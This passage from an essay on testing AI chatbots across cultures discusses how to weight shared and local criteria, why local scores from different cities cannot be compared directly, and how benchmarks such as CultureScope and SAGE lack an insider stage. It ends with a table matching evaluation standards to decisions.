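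The people who would suffer from bad advice have the best claim to set the weights. The association in Kumasi could show residents pairs of faulty replies, one that breaks a core criterion and one that breaks a local one, and ask which would do more harm. If residents consider a local fault twice as serious as a core one and the two parts are equally long, $w$ is one third, and Model B wins by about 67 to 53. The association and the company should agree on the weights before anyone sees the scores.

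Sometimes no weighting is appropriate, because an average lets good performance on one part make up for bad performance on the other. A user who has just insulted her colleague gains nothing from the chatbot's sound advice on budgeting. A minimum score for each part avoids this problem. With a minimum of 60, Model A fails in Kumasi whatever it scores on the core items. The company can also set its own minimums. Residents might accept a generous present for an official who has sped up a permit, but the company would still have good reason to reject advice that amounts to a bribe.

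### Comparing two communities

Model B scores 65 on the local items in Kumasi. A score of 50 on the local items in Chengdu would not show that it serves Chengdu worse, because the two cities use different questions. The Chengdu items may be harder, or the judges there may be stricter. *Cross-cultural Psychology*, an encyclopedia article, gives the rule that "only etic items can be used to compare cultures", although both emic and etic items can describe a single culture.

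A tester can learn a little more by having residents answer the same questions and mixing their replies with the model's before the judges score them. If residents average 90 in Kumasi and 70 in Chengdu, the model reaches about 72% of the residents' score in Kumasi and 71% in Chengdu, so the 15-point gap almost disappears. A model can also score higher than residents, however. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) used cultural consensus theory to compare ten models with human respondents, and in some domains the models agreed with the group's shared answers more closely than people did. According to the study, this means the models were closer to the majority, not that they had better cultural knowledge.

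Triandis and colleagues describe a stronger method for measures built separately in each culture. If each measure relates to other variables in the same way, the measures probably have a similar meaning. The company could check whether, in both cities, higher local scores go with fewer complaints and more users following the advice. That pattern would support treating the two local scores as measures of the same kind of quality, but it would not make a 65 in one city equal to a 65 in the other.

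The core scores are better for comparing the cities if the items are about equally difficult in both and the judges are equally strict. The local scores are still useful for comparing models within each city. In Kumasi, for example, Models A and B answered the same questions and were scored by the same judges.

### Whether existing hybrids have an insider stage

Some recent tests of language models combine a shared framework with content from particular cultures. For *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had experts in cultural studies draw up a schema of 140 dimensions, from parking regulations to the role of women in the family. To fill in the schema for each culture, software turns dimensions into Google queries, such as "Celebration of Festivals in Spanish culture", and GPT-4o filters and summarises the pages. The researchers add material from selected websites, such as the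 Cultural Atlas of the Australian broadcaster SBS. A model then writes questions from the summaries. For Chinese and Spanish culture, this produced about 12,000 pieces of knowledge and 44,100 questions.

The content is local in that it is about a particular place, but members of the culture have little say in it. Two annotators per culture checked a sample and accepted 97% to 99% of the pieces of knowledge and at least 99% of the questions. They looked for errors of fact or expression in the knowledge, and for contradictions between each question, its answer and its source. Nobody asked them whether the questions were about things that matter to people in China or Spain.

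The schema has separate dimensions for bringing gifts to a host, handing over gifts, gifts for children and opening gifts, but none for reciprocating a gift or favour. A page about hospitality might mention reciprocation, but no query targets it. *Ren qing*, which Cheung's team found by starting from Chinese sources, could therefore be almost absent from a test of Chinese culture. Yet the schema includes all six of Hofstede's dimensions, even uncertainty avoidance, which Minkov and Kaasa could not replicate.

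Zhang and colleagues grouped the collected knowledge into 1,100 keywords to enrich the schema. The keywords add detail within the existing dimensions, but the search can seldom find a missing dimension because it only collects pages about those already on the list.

The shared schema doesn't make the scores comparable either. GPT-4o correctly answered 87.5% of the English questions about Spanish culture and 78.0% of those about Chinese culture, but the two sets of questions came from different web pages, so the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty. "Spanish culture" is also poorly defined, since the material covers both drinking habits in Spain and chores in "Hispanic households". CultureScope is a broad knowledge test that developers can extend to other countries with little work, but in Berry's terms it is still an imposed etic with local examples.

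SAGE, from *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to Berry's sequence. It uses about 210 concepts each for Chinese and Spanish, in nine categories such as "Ethics and Values" and "Life and Practices". Experts first compiled a pool of concepts that recur across cultures. A language model then proposed culture-specific concepts, and the experts decided which to include. Every concept needed support from at least one academic source, preferably from scholarship within the culture.

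SAGE also has a label, "Cultural Vacancy", for a concept with no counterpart in the other culture. The Chinese *yuan*, for example, should not be equated with the Spanish *destino* (destiny). This is an improvement on tests that require a translation for everything, because it doesn't force an equivalence where the cultures differ.

But SAGE's insider stage consists mainly of books and four academics. Three of the four list Chinese among their working languages and two list Spanish, but their profiles don't say where they grew up. Native speakers checked whether the wrong answers were plausible, after the experts had chosen the concepts. Scholars can describe their own culture well, but nobody tested whether the concepts could be used to predict what ordinary people in China or Spain would accept.

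The order of the stages is also a problem. The nine categories and the shared pool came before the culture-specific concepts, so local findings could add entries but not remove or create a category. Eight of the nine categories contain the same number of concepts in the Chinese and Spanish lists, and the ninth differs by one. Two independent studies would be unlikely to match so closely, so the design probably evened out the numbers.

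SAGE offers a useful technique for local items, which is to test the model with and without a definition of the relevant concept. Its questions don't name the concept they test, and GPT-4o got only 41% of the points in Chinese. When the prompt added a one-sentence definition, its score rose to 85%. Some of that rise may come from the definition giving away the answer, but the result suggests that GPT-4o often failed to identify which concept a situation called for. In the favours test, the company could run the local items with and without a short explanation of the custom. If the explanation removes most of the errors, adding it to the chatbot's instructions may be enough.

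*CultureSynth* (2025) relies on a model even more, using a language model in the role of an expert to supply over a thousand country-specific topics for each language. This method is likely to miss the customs that models have the least information about, which are the ones a local test most needs to include.

None of these three tests has the insider stage that Berry's sequence requires. A developer could add it to CultureScope or SAGE without starting again. People in each culture would describe the part of life in question without seeing the schema. The developer would then add any dimensions these descriptions required and delete those that no culture's members recognised.

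### Objections from both sides

One objection is that as more communities are added, the shared core will shrink until it is banal. If each community had an independent 80% chance of accepting each of 20 criteria, two communities would both accept about 13 of them, but ten would all accept only about two (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If those two were that a reply should be polite and should mention the favour, almost every model would pass.

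This is a serious problem if the core contains only rules that everyone accepts, but a core can also consist of distinctions, like the anthropologists' list for kinship terms. A similar list for favours would cover who should return a favour, when, in what form, how publicly, and whether the value should match. The question of when to return a favour makes sense in both Kumasi and Chengdu, even though the answers are opposite. The company could then report how often a model gets the timing right in each city, by that city's standard.

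The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues did something similar on a large scale. According to *Cross-cultural Psychology*, they placed 600 concepts on three shared dimensions of meaning (evaluation, potency and activity) in 27 cultures, but measured each dimension in a way suited to the culture. Sharing dimensions doesn't make the local standards equally difficult to meet, because the right timing may be easier to learn in one city than in the other.

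Emic critics can object that somebody still chooses which communities to study. If a company starts with its largest markets, the core will consist of what those markets share, and it will already be set when a smaller community joins. The remedy is to reconsider the core whenever a community joins, but if the items change, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The company can use the old and new items together for a while, though this requires more testing.

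The case against using only local tests is just as strong. A chatbot might give good advice to people in Accra and bad advice to people in a poor rural district, but each community would see only its own score on its own questions. Without a shared measure, a community that suspects it is getting worse service can't prove it, and a company can't tell which community to help first.

A company could collect comparable evidence across cultures by asking users everywhere whether they followed the AI system's advice and whether it caused trouble. People in some places may be slower to admit trouble, so the measure isn't perfect, but it doesn't require a shared theory of culture or agreement between users in Kumasi and Chengdu on what a good reply is.

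### Matching the standard to the decision

| Decision | Standard it needs | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several countries a model's expressed values are closest to | Etic: the same survey questions in every country | Answers question by question, with the range across prompts |
| Whether a chatbot may give advice in one community | Emic: criteria that its members set, plus minimum standards for safety and law | Pass or fail on each part, with any split between subgroups |
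| Which of two models to use in one community | Both: core and local items, with weights agreed beforehand | Both scores for each model, and the weight at which the ranking changes |
| Which model to use in many communities | Both: the core for comparison and a local minimum in each place | The core score, and the places where the model fails the minimum |
| Whether one community gets worse service than another | Etic: shared items or outcomes, after checks that they are comparable | The gap between communities; no ranking by local scores |
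| What to improve for a particular community | Emic: local items, with and without an explanation of the custom | The faults that members consider most serious |
| Whether a new version is worse than the last | Whichever standard the earlier test used, with the same items and judges | The change in each part separately |
| Whether a set of stories or images stereotypes a group | Both: counts across groups, and the judgment of the people portrayed | The difference in frequency, and what those people object to |
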